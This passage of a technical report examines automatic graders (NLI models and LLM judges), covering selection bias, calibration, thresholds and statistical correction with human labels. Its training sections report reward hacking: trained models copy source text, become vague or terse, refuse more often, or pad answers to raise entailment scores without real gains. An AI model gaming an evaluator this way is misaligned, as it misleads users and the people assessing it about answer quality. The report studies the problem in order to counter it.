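Here *h*² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality, *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores, and *κ* is how many standard deviations the highest of *n* scores lies above the mean on average (1.54 for ten answers). If *h*² is 0.5 and *σ* is 0.10, the highest-scoring of ten answers scores about 0.15 above the mean on average, but its quality is only about 0.08 above the mean, half the gain in score.

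A model that is calibrated on ordinary answers can still overrate answers selected for their high scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an accurate and calibrated model greatly overestimates the result of the choice it ranks highest. The model had little data on choices like that one, and its errors there barely affect its average accuracy.

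Experiments with real evaluators show the same pattern. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), quality rose and then fell as the number of samples increased. However, quality was measured by a larger model rather than by people, and the evaluators were not NLI models. Two older studies used NLI models to choose between summaries. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020), a model trained on MultiNLI ranked pairs of sentences reasonably well but failed at picking a correct summary from five. Goyal and Durrett's *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) tested a similar model on 373 choices between two summaries. The model's accuracy on these choices fluctuated widely during training and did not follow its accuracy at labelling entailment, so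 a better NLI model is not necessarily better at selection.

Researchers still build systems that select this way. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) searches for an answer that an NLI model scores highly against the retrieved evidence. Each sentence in the answer gets the highest score it receives from any snippet, so adding snippets raises the chance of accepting an unsupported sentence.

### Training a summariser on entailment

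Reinforcement learning can go further than selection because it changes the model to make high-scoring texts more common, including texts the original model would hardly ever have written.

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, applied it to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They started with a model trained on existing summaries, then rewarded it when the article entailed its summary. The judge of entailment was the 11-billion-parameter NLI model from *TRUE*. To stop the summariser from drifting too far, they subtracted a penalty:

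reward = (1 − *α*) × log(entailment score) − *α* × drift

Drift, which researchers call a KL penalty, measures how much more likely the new model is than the original to write the summary. The table compares the original model with two trained versions, with *α* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.1. The *α* = 0.1 version also sampled words more randomly, so the penalty is not the only difference. The human figures come from 100 summaries per model, with three raters each.

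| | Original | Stronger penalty | Weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model accepts the summary | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People find it fully supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People find it covers the main point | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of words that appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

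This is good evidence that training on an entailment score can improve real consistency. The figure from human raters rose by 29 points, almost as much as the NLI model's, which rose by 31. There was plenty of room to improve, since raters found only 24% of the dataset's own reference summaries fully supported.

The evaluator became much less useful for finding the remaining errors, however. After training with the weaker penalty, it rejected 5.3% of summaries while people rejected 43.4%. Even if all its rejections were right, its specificity was at most 12%. Before training, its specificity could have been that low only if it had rejected every summary that people accepted. (This assumes that the 100 rated summaries are typical of the test set.)

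Roit and colleagues examined 39 of these summaries that most raters had rejected. In 28, the fault was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. One summary correctly called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, but the article didn't mention this. The NLI model had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts from its own training. Training on the reward could not teach the summariser to avoid errors that the NLI model missed.

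The summaries also became vaguer. The researchers studied 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, mostly from rejected to accepted. In 27, the summariser had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had used a broader description, such as "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". As in the reference-to-answer direction, a vaguer text passes more easily. The vagueness did little harm in one-sentence news summaries, and raters found the shorter ones better at covering the main point. A summariser with only 220 million parameters shortened its summaries much more, to about half the length of the references. Copying was a smaller problem, as the summaries used more words from the article but few long passages.

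### OLAPH: preferred medical answers chosen by metrics

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, trained models to answer patients' questions using the opposite direction of entailment. They sampled six answers to each question and gave each answer a total score with three parts:

- word overlap with a reference answer (three versions of ROUGE),
- similarity of meaning to the reference (BLEURT and BERTScore),
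- "factuality", which is the comprehensiveness measure from K-QA minus its hallucination rate, both as percentages.

For the third part, BioBERT, a small medical language model trained on NLI data, tested whether the answer entailed or contradicted each reference statement. Answers with a total score above 200 became examples to prefer, and the rest became examples to avoid. The researchers trained the model on these preferences, sampled new answers from it and repeated the process.

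After one round of training, the factuality scores of five open models on K-QA's physician-written references rose by 9 to 77 points. BioMistral's rose the most, from −26 to 51. A further test with BioMistral suggests that the gain came from training on the entailment score itself. When that score had no weight in training, factuality stayed at about 33 through two rounds, although word overlap more than doubled. When it had full weight, factuality rose from 38 to 87.

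Jeong and colleagues checked these gains with FActScore, which was not part of the training score. It splits an answer into facts and uses GPT-3.5 to compare them with retrieved documents. Scores fell after an initial stage of ordinary fine-tuning, then rose considerably over the preference rounds. This is useful support, but people did not rate the trained models' answers. The three physicians in the study compared GPT-4's answers with K-QA's to decide whether GPT-4 could write references for other questions. The claim that the trained models match medical experts on factuality therefore rests on automatic metrics.

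In one of the paper's examples, a patient asked whether hydroxyzine is safe to take with Zyrtec, another allergy drug. After two rounds of training, a model's answer received the maximum factuality score of 100, even though it misspelled hydroxyzine six different ways and never mentioned Zyrtec. Jeong and colleagues also noticed that repetitive answers from one untrained model may have scored too well, and they recommend a second metric or a human check.

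### Newer models and the same incentives

Current models learn similar shortcuts. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classified as supported by the passages. Copied sentences nearly always pass this test, so a model can raise its reward by copying more. Suppose, for illustration, that 96% of copied sentences and 85% of the model's own sentences pass. Raising the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% then increases the reward from 0.89 to 0.93, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

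The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on one benchmark. "Expected answers found" is the share of the benchmark's short reference answers that appear in the model's answers.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 39% | 74 | 6% | 46% |
| Reward alone | 99% | 73% | 14 | 0% | 28% |
| Reward with drift penalty | 92% | 39% | 60 | 15% | 42% |
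| Reward with copying penalty | 92% | 12% | 37 | 65% | 20% |

The reward rose in all three cases, but the answers contained less of what the questions asked for. The drift penalty prevented extra copying, yet refusals more than doubled. The copying penalty led the model to refuse to answer most questions.

Pham and colleagues got better results by crediting a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it and the question alone does not support it. The last condition excludes empty sentences such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Two annotators, who didn't know which model had written what, labelled one sentence from the original model and one from the trained model for each of 250 questions. They found 33.2% of the original model's sentences unsupported and 24.8% of the trained model's (p = 0.01). The drop on the same benchmark was larger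 with Gemma-4-31B as a separate LLM judge, from 27.9% to 17.4%.

Rewards based on claims can also encourage padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding only the share of claims that are correct tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers, so its reward adds terms for detail and relevance. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out that the main term of this reward is *S* / (1 + *T*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number of claims. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten gets 0.82 on this term. Adding one true but irrelevant claim raises this to 0.83, and the relevance term contributed too little to prevent such additions.

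Amatya and colleagues retrained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with this method and four others. On the main measures, none of the retrained models was significantly more factual than the starting model. One method had the highest precision on biographies because its answers had shrunk to about one short sentence, with 0.4 supported claims on average. The training runs were often shorter than the original runs, so these results don't prove that the methods fail at full scale.

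### Changing the reward or limiting the search

Mixed rewards can remove a particular shortcut. *G-CARL* (2026), a method for explaining medical reports, combines precision and coverage through their harmonic mean, so an answer with perfect precision but 10% coverage scores only 0.18. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses a stricter rule for a medical model that searches for evidence. The model gets credit for a correct answer only if an NLI model finds every claim in its explanation supported by the source it cites. A reward for accuracy alone had raised the share of uncited or unsupported claims from 16.5% to 31.8%. The mixed reward lowered it to 4.7%, with slightly better accuracy.

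But each added term is another imperfect measure that a model can satisfy in an unhelpful way, as the copying penalty shows. A drift penalty is more general because it limits how far the model can move towards any evaluator error, but it also limits real improvement. In the summarisation study, the stronger penalty kept length and wording closer to the original but gave less than half the human-rated gain in consistency.

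The simplest precaution when picking the best of *n* answers by score is to keep *n* small. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends a rule that favours high scores without always taking the top one. This rule helped in tests where the researchers had deliberately made the highest scores misleading.

### Testing with a different evaluator and with people

The evaluator used in training should not also be used for the final test. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly separates the two. Chen, Zhang and Cai used GPT-5.5 for the final test instead of their NLI model, so the fall from 31.8% to 4.7% doesn't depend on the NLI model's scores.

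As with averaging over several graders, a second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes. It also helps less if researchers use it to decide which training run to publish, because they are then selecting on its errors as well. Pham and colleagues report an encouraging result. Their separate judge agreed with people on 90.8% of the trained models' sentences and 85.5% of the original models', so its agreement with people did not fall after training.

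Human labels are the most direct check, but they must be for answers written after training or selection, because error rates measured beforehand can be badly out of date, as the summarisation study shows. The same applies to exams, because test-takers who know a program will grade them may write to score well with it.

Few training studies include such labels, and their samples are small. Amatya and colleagues labelled 300 claims, only 50 for each version of the model. Their automatic evaluator matched the human consensus on 84% of the claims and was mostly too strict. Where both annotators agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Training therefore doesn't always leave an evaluator too lenient, though these methods had barely improved the scores. The human labels of trained models' output described here all record whether a source or search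 results support the output. OLAPH is closest to the grading in this report, because it trained on a small NLI model's comparison of answers with written references, but it has no human labels for the trained models.

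## Turning scores into probabilities that an answer is correct

An entailment score of 0.8 usually doesn't mean an 80% chance that people will accept the answer, even when nobody selected the answer by its score. The score estimates the probability of a label, which the NLI model learned from captions and other short texts. About a third of the pairs in the usual training sets are entailments, whereas people accepted about 73% of the answers in DIVER-QA. The error counts in that study imply that people accepted about 36% of the answers that Balamurali and Cheng's NLI model rejected, so a low score doesn't reliably indicate a wrong answer. Some scores between 0 and 1 aren't meant as probabilities. For example, Yotkova and colleagues tuned CAP to put answers in the right order.

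Neural networks also tend to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a modern image classifier's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident.

### Measuring calibration

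An evaluator is calibrated if people accept about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8, and likewise for every other score. To check this, a researcher collects human verdicts on a sample of answers, groups the answers by score, and compares each group's average score with the share that people accepted. The table shows this comparison for 200 invented answers.

| Score | Answers | Average score | Accepted by people | Gap |
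|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 40 | 0.05 | 12 (30%) | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 12 (60%) | 0.20 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.65 | 14 (70%) | 0.05 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 120 | 0.95 | 108 (90%) | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots the accepted shares against the average scores. If the evaluator is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the lowest scores are too low and the highest are too high, the usual pattern of overconfidence.

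The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(40 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.05 + 120 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.105

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the verdict, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. An accepted answer that scores 0.95 has a squared difference of 0.05², or 0.0025, while a rejected answer with the same score has one of 0.95², or about 0.90. If every answer has its group's average score, the Brier score for the table is 0.159. Replacing each score with the accepted share of its group reduces the ECE to 0 but the Brier score only to 0.141, because right and wrong answers within a group still get the same score.

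ECE and the Brier score are best read together. An evaluator that gave every answer a score of 0.73, the overall share accepted, would have an ECE of 0 on this sample but be useless for grading individual answers. Its Brier score would be 0.197, worse than that of the uncalibrated scores.

Small samples inflate the measured ECE. With 20 answers in a group, the accepted share can easily be 10 percentage points off by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated evaluator would have an ECE of about 0.04 on a sample like this one.

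### Choosing a threshold

If a study needs only verdicts, the researcher can skip calibration and choose a threshold using human labels. The researcher tries several thresholds on one labelled sample, keeps the best, and measures its performance on another sample. Which threshold is best depends on the criterion used. This table shows three thresholds applied to the same 200 answers, of which people accepted 73%.

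| Threshold | Accuracy | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81% | 0.44 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 79% | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 0.52 | 60% |

The threshold with the highest accuracy overstates the pass rate by seven points. Maximizing accuracy means accepting all 20 answers in the second group, since people accepted most of them, so the 8 wrong ones are counted as right. The highest threshold is the least accurate of the three but has the largest Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). It would therefore preserve the most of a real gap between two systems, if its error rates were the same for both.

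A sample of 200 is also too small to show which threshold is best. The lowest threshold agrees with people on four more answers than 0.50 does, because people accepted 12 of the 20 answers that scored between the two thresholds and rejected 8. Twenty fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about half the time. The best threshold may differ for another dataset or for wordier answers, as Santilli and colleagues found with several metrics.

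To estimate the pass rate, a researcher can average calibrated probabilities instead of counting verdicts. In the example, 40 answers at 0.30, 20 at 0.60, 20 at 0.70 and 120 at 0.90 average 0.73.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) measured how far pass rates can go wrong with LLM judges by comparing 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 ratings from workers experienced in the relevant occupation. On the nine-point scale the workers used, 7 or more meant that the AI's work was acceptable without edits. The workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' pass rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Even so, every judge put pairs of responses in the workers' order more often than chance. One judge's average rating was only 0.12 points too high, but it overstated the share of acceptable responses by 17.3 percentage points because its ratings bunched near the cut-off.

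Calibration removed most of the error in the judges' average ratings, but the calibrated ratings explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. The calibrated ratings would therefore have a standard deviation of at most about 0.55 points, compared with 1.9 for the workers' ratings. Because they vary so little, applying the cut-off of 7 to them could still give a badly wrong pass rate.

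### Three ways to rescale the scores

The simplest way to calibrate a classifier is temperature scaling, which divides its outputs by a number *T* before the softmax. In the first section's worked example, the outputs were 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, which gave an entailment score of 0.79. With *T* = 2 they become 1.0, 0.25 and −0.5, and the score falls to 0.59. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The researcher tries many values on a labelled sample and keeps the one that fits best.

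Temperature scaling assumes that the model is overconfident or underconfident to the same degree everywhere. It can't correct an evaluator that is generally too strict. If "neutral" is more probable than "entailment", the entailment score stays below 0.5 at every temperature, even if people accept most answers of that kind. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so a few hundred labels are probably enough. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) used 260 to 540 labelled student answers per dataset to calibrate a language model that graded exams.

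Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, can also correct strictness. It first converts the score *s* to log-odds, *z* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and then calculates

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*az* + *b*))

Here *a* makes the scores more or less extreme, and *b* moves all of them up or down. With *a* = 0.52 and *b* = 0.68, the average scores in the invented table (0.05, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.95) become 0.30, 0.62, 0.73 and 0.90, close to the shares of answers that people accepted. The method assumes that the log-odds of acceptance rise linearly with the log-odds of the score.

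*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) reports that Platt scaling did poorly when applied directly to probabilities and much better when they were first converted to log-odds. Balamurali and Cheng's logistic regression on DIVER-QA uses the raw entailment score, along with the string flag, so converting the score to log-odds may improve the fit.

Isotonic regression assumes only that people accept high-scoring answers at least as often as low-scoring ones. It sorts the labelled answers from lowest to highest score and starts with a probability of 1 for each accepted answer and 0 for each rejected one. Wherever an answer has a higher probability than the next answer in the list, it replaces both probabilities with their average, and it repeats this until no such pair is left. Suppose six answers score 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, and people reject the first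 and third. The second answer starts with a higher probability than the third, so both become 0.5, and the six probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.

The example also shows a weakness of the method, since three accepted answers are too few to justify certainty about every score above 0.60. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, compared logistic scaling with isotonic regression using 32 to 8,192 labelled cases. Logistic scaling did better with fewer than about 2,000, and even very small samples improved on the raw scores. They tested boosted decision trees, whose errors suit logistic scaling, so 2,000 is only a rough guide for NLI models. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found the opposite with only tens of labels for very rare image categories. For grading, logistic scaling on a few hundred labels seems a sensible default, with isotonic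 regression as an alternative if there are thousands.

Researchers should test any calibration method on labels that they didn't use to fit it. If the raters make mistakes in their labels, the calibrated score predicts the raters' judgement rather than whether the answer is correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyses this problem for LLM judges.

### How well calibrated are NLI models?

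NLI models are fairly well calibrated on their own task. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained BERT and RoBERTa on the caption dataset and tested them on captions and on MultiNLI, which the models had not seen. They fitted the temperature on captions only. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Captions, raw | Captions, scaled | MultiNLI, raw | MultiNLI, scaled |
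|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| RoBERTa | 1.9 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The temperature fitted on captions also helped on MultiNLI, but such transfer isn't reliable. Desai and Durrett also trained the models to recognise paraphrases among Quora questions, then tested them on tweets, where the ECE was still 7 to 8 points after scaling. Graded answers probably differ from NLI training data at least as much as tweets differ from Quora questions. These figures also measure confidence in the most probable label, not how well the entailment score predicts whether people will accept an answer.

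A model can also have a low ECE and still match the spread of human opinion poorly. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested RoBERTa on the caption pairs in ChaosNLI, each of which has 100 human labels. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between the model's probabilities and the shares of human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling corrected some very bad predictions but made some good ones worse.

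Baan and colleagues then calculated the ECE of an imaginary classifier that always gives the exact share of people who chose each label. It was 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's, because ECE treats the majority label as the correct one. If 60 of 100 people choose "entailment", this classifier gives it a probability of 0.6, but ECE always counts "entailment" as correct, so the classifier looks underconfident.

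*Capturing Label Distribution* (2021) is more positive, reporting that calibration roughly halved the divergence between predicted and human label shares. Its divergence measure heavily penalises probabilities near 0 for labels that some people chose, so making the predictions less extreme improves the result a lot.

Someone calibrating a grader therefore has to decide whether 0.6 should mean a 60% chance that one rater accepts the answer or a 60% chance that most raters do. Fitting to single raters' verdicts estimates the first probability, and fitting to majority verdicts estimates the second, which will usually be closer to 0 or 1.

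Recent work on calibrating automatic graders mostly concerns LLMs. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on students' science answers. Asking a model to state its confidence gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166. Using the probability of its "yes" or "no" gave 0.235, and grading each answer five times and counting the votes gave 0.229. Across the first two methods, 86% of the confidence values were above 0.8, although the models were right only about 70–78% of the time. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore accept most verdicts.

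Raikote and colleagues found that the best temperature was 1.82 for engineering answers, 1.17 for school science and 0.34 for a data-mining course. The last value means that the model was underconfident on that course, although the paper describes such models as generally overconfident. Scaling reduced the ECE from 0.270 to 0.094 for the data-mining course and from 0.097 to 0.046 for engineering. The ECE barely changed for school science, where it was already below 0.09. Using a temperature from another subject could therefore worsen calibration.

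None of these studies calibrates a frozen NLI model's entailment scores against human judgements of answers and then tests that calibration on a new system.

### When the share of correct answers changes

Suppose a researcher calibrates a grader on answers from a system that is right 70% of the time, then uses it on a system that is right 30% of the time. The calibrated probabilities will be too high, because an answer with a score that both right and wrong answers often get is less likely to be right when wrong answers are more common.

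The correction uses odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds for an answer are the overall odds multiplied by how much more often right answers get that score than wrong ones do. If only the overall odds change, we can swap the old ones for the new ones:

- A calibrated probability of 0.80 has odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
- The overall odds were 70/30, or 7/3, and are now 30/70, or 3/7. The ratio of new to old is 9/49.
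- The corrected odds are 4 × 9/49, or about 0.73.
- The corrected probability is 0.73 / 1.73, or about 0.42.

After the correction, an answer that had looked likely to be right is more likely to be wrong. In logistic scaling, the correction lowers *b* by about 1.69 and leaves *a* unchanged.

The correction needs the new share of right answers, which can be estimated from a small human-labelled sample. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a method that needs no new labels. The method starts from the old share, corrects every probability, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new share, and repeats until the share stops changing. It relies on the original probabilities being well calibrated.

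Both the correction and this method work only if the distribution of scores stays the same among right answers and among wrong answers. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls a change in the share of right answers that meets this condition prior probability shift. The condition often fails when the system changes, because a strong system's wrong answers may be near misses that score highly, while a weak system's may be off topic. If the weak system's wrong answers score around 0.80 only half as often as the strong system's do, the corrected odds that an answer with that score is right double to 1.47, which raises the probability from 0.42 to 0.60.

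Differential error breaks the assumption even when the share stays the same. The terse and wordy systems from the section on comparisons are both right 80% of the time, but among the answers that the evaluator rejects, 19% of the terse system's are right, compared with 48% of the wordy system's. A calibration fitted to both systems together would give every rejected answer a 0.37 probability of being right, which is correct on average but too high for the terse system and too low for the wordy one. One solution is to add answer length, or another likely cause of error, as an input to the logistic regression. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) describes such a model for LLM judges.

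Each new judge also needs its own calibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on a fixed set of human-scored conversations, then rescaling its scores to have the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. This makes different judges' scores easier to compare, but it doesn't make them accurate predictions of human scores. If a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human scores, conversations it scores two standard deviations above the mean will, on average, be only about one standard deviation above the mean in the human scores.

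### Sending uncertain answers to people

We can also use calibrated probabilities to choose which answers a person should read. In the invented sample, the most accurate threshold leaves 38 wrong verdicts among 200. If people grade the 40 answers that scored between 0.25 and 0.75, and we treat their verdicts as correct, the number of wrong verdicts falls to 24. Having people grade 40 random answers instead would reduce it to about 30, so choosing by score prevents roughly six more errors.

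However, middling raw scores are not always the most uncertain. People accepted 30% of the answers in the lowest group, so rejecting one of these is as likely to be a mistake as accepting one that scored between 0.50 and 0.75. If people also read the lowest group, 12 errors would remain, and the number of answers they read would rise from 40 to 80. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than an extra reading. If it is five times as bad, people should read every answer with a chance of error above 20%.

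Researchers measure the saving in two main ways. An accuracy–rejection curve shows how accurate the grader's remaining verdicts are as people take over more of the uncertain answers. Coverage at a fixed error rate is the share of answers the grader can handle alone while getting, say, no more than 10% of them wrong. In Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' study, this coverage, based on the larger models' stated confidence, averaged 31% on school science answers, 17% on answers about electricity and 4% on long chemistry answers.

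*Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on school science, using a language model with 20 billion parameters. The model's verdicts were 70% accurate overall, and about 90% accurate after the researchers set aside the least certain 40%. Their method combined three measures of the model's confidence with the length of the student's answer and a measure of how mixed the human marks were for similar answers. Adding the last input improved the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.138. The best single measure of confidence had a worse Brier score than the combined method, 0.186, but a lower ECE (0.029 compared with 0.044). The researchers fitted the method using about 450 human-marked answers from the same test set, so it may do less well on new questions.

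The human effort of grading should also include labelling answers for calibration. If calibration takes 300 labels and people then read 20% of the answers, grading 1,000 answers takes 500 readings, while grading 10,000 takes 2,300.

Some of the answers that the grader marks alone also need checking. Raikote and colleagues simulated a grader that passed uncertain answers to teachers, using existing marks as the teachers' verdicts, and retrained it on the corrections. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises larger differences in marks more heavily. On the data-mining course, the grader marked 35% of the answers alone, with an agreement of 0.88 compared with 0.54 on the rest, but this was only 46 answers. On one later batch of school science answers, it marked 43% alone. Its agreement on these was only 0.41, not much better than the 0.33 on the rest, and teachers who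 saw only the answers passed to them would not have noticed.

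## Correcting average scores with a sample of human labels

A researcher can estimate a system's average accuracy without a reliable grade for every answer, or even calibrated scores. If people label a random sample of the answers, the researcher can estimate how far off the evaluator's average is and correct it. This gives an estimate of the share of answers that people would accept, with a margin of error.

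Suppose a system has answered 10,000 questions and people would accept 70% of its answers. The evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and people label 200 of the answers.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

The evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it passes 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69% of all the answers. In general,

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

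Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.69 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.49 / 0.70, or 70%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The correction uses only the verdicts, so it works the same way for an NLI model.

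The raw 69% is close to the system's true accuracy only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at that level. The same evaluator would give 55% to a system that is right half the time and 83% to one that is right 90% of the time.

The denominator is Youden's index from the previous section, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. We can measure this with the standard error, the typical size of an estimate's chance error (the 95% margin of error is about twice as large). If we knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the standard error of the corrected rate would be 0.007. But we have to estimate them from about 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which raises it to 0.034. Averaging the 200 human labels without using the evaluator would give 0.032, so the correction is slightly worse here.

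The correction can become useless with a weaker evaluator. If the index is 0.1, an error of two percentage points in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an LLM judge checking a transaction agent flagged no defects in a whole batch. No adjustment to a rate of zero could show how many defects the judge had missed.

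### Correcting with the average difference

Another method avoids the division. The average human verdict on all the answers equals the average automatic grade plus the average difference between the two. We know the average grade, and a random sample is enough to estimate the difference:

corrected average = mean grade on all answers + mean of (human verdict − grade) on the labelled sample

In a typical sample of 200, people accept 14 answers that the evaluator rejects and reject 12 that it accepts. The mean difference is (14 − 12) / 200 = 0.01, so the corrected average is 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.70.

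The estimate is more precise than the labels alone because the difference is 0 for 87% of the answers and so varies less than the human verdicts do. The variance of the difference is 0.07 + 0.06 − 0.01², or about 0.13, compared with 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 for the verdicts. The standard error is therefore

√(0.13 / 200 + 0.69 × 0.31 / 10,000) ≈ 0.026

Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 310 of them.

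Survey statisticians have long used this difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities. The method requires no assumptions about how the grader works, and the grades can be raw entailment scores instead of verdicts. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) tests methods of this kind, using the NLI model from *TRUE* to check whether a document supported a system's answer.

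A refinement gives the grades a weight, *λ*:

corrected average = mean human verdict on the sample + *λ* × (mean grade on all answers − mean grade on the sample)

Suppose the evaluator accepts 73% of the sample but 69% of all the answers. The sample then probably contains too many right answers, which makes the human average too high. The weight *λ* sets how much of the four-point gap to subtract from that average. Setting *λ* to 1 subtracts all of it, which is the plain difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the evaluator. The best weight is close to the share of accepted answers that are right (91% here) minus the share of rejected answers that are right (23%), or about 0.68. This weight lowers the standard error to 0.024, which would take about 380 labels instead of 200 without the evaluator. Statisticians call this technique control variates, and recent AI papers call a version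 of it PPI++.

The table gives the approximate standard errors for three evaluators, with 200 labels and a true rate of 70%. Using the labels alone gives a standard error of 0.032 in every case.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Rogan–Gladen | Plain difference | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| 0.75 and 0.65 | 0.080 | 0.037 | 0.030 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.046 | 0.032 |

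Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this order holds in general for large samples. When the labels are a random sample of the graded answers, the plain difference estimator is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the evaluator is perfect. With yes-or-no verdicts, the difference estimator with the best weighting is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions.

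### How many labels a good evaluator saves

The number of human labels saved depends on the correlation *ρ* between the grades and the labels. For yes-or-no verdicts, *ρ* is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) from the first section. If there are many more graded answers than labelled ones, the weighted estimator reduces the number of labels needed for the same precision by a fraction *ρ*². Halving the number of labels therefore requires a correlation of 0.71.

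The NLI model in DIVER-QA had an MCC of 0.65, which would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 42%. Williams found a correlation of 0.30 between entailment scores and ratings of clinical summaries, which would reduce the number by only 9%.

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a better evaluator. If the error rates are estimated from the same random sample, its variance is (1 − *ρ*²) / *ρ*² times that of the labels alone, so it helps only if the correlation is above 0.71. For the DIVER-QA model, the variance would be 37% larger than with the labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini met that standard on AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task.

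Chen, Lu and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, with about 40 to 50 labelled votes for each pair of models. Their 90% intervals were 76–96 percentage points wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 27–30 points wide with the weighted estimator and its close relatives. The usual formula gives about 24–26 points for the labels alone, which the comparison leaves out. The judges were weak, with a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46, and seem to have added no precision.

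The weighted estimator can do slightly worse than the labels alone, because the researcher has to estimate the weight from the same labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the method improves on the labels alone only above a minimum number of labels, which depends on the correlation. If the correlation is zero, the method never improves on them.

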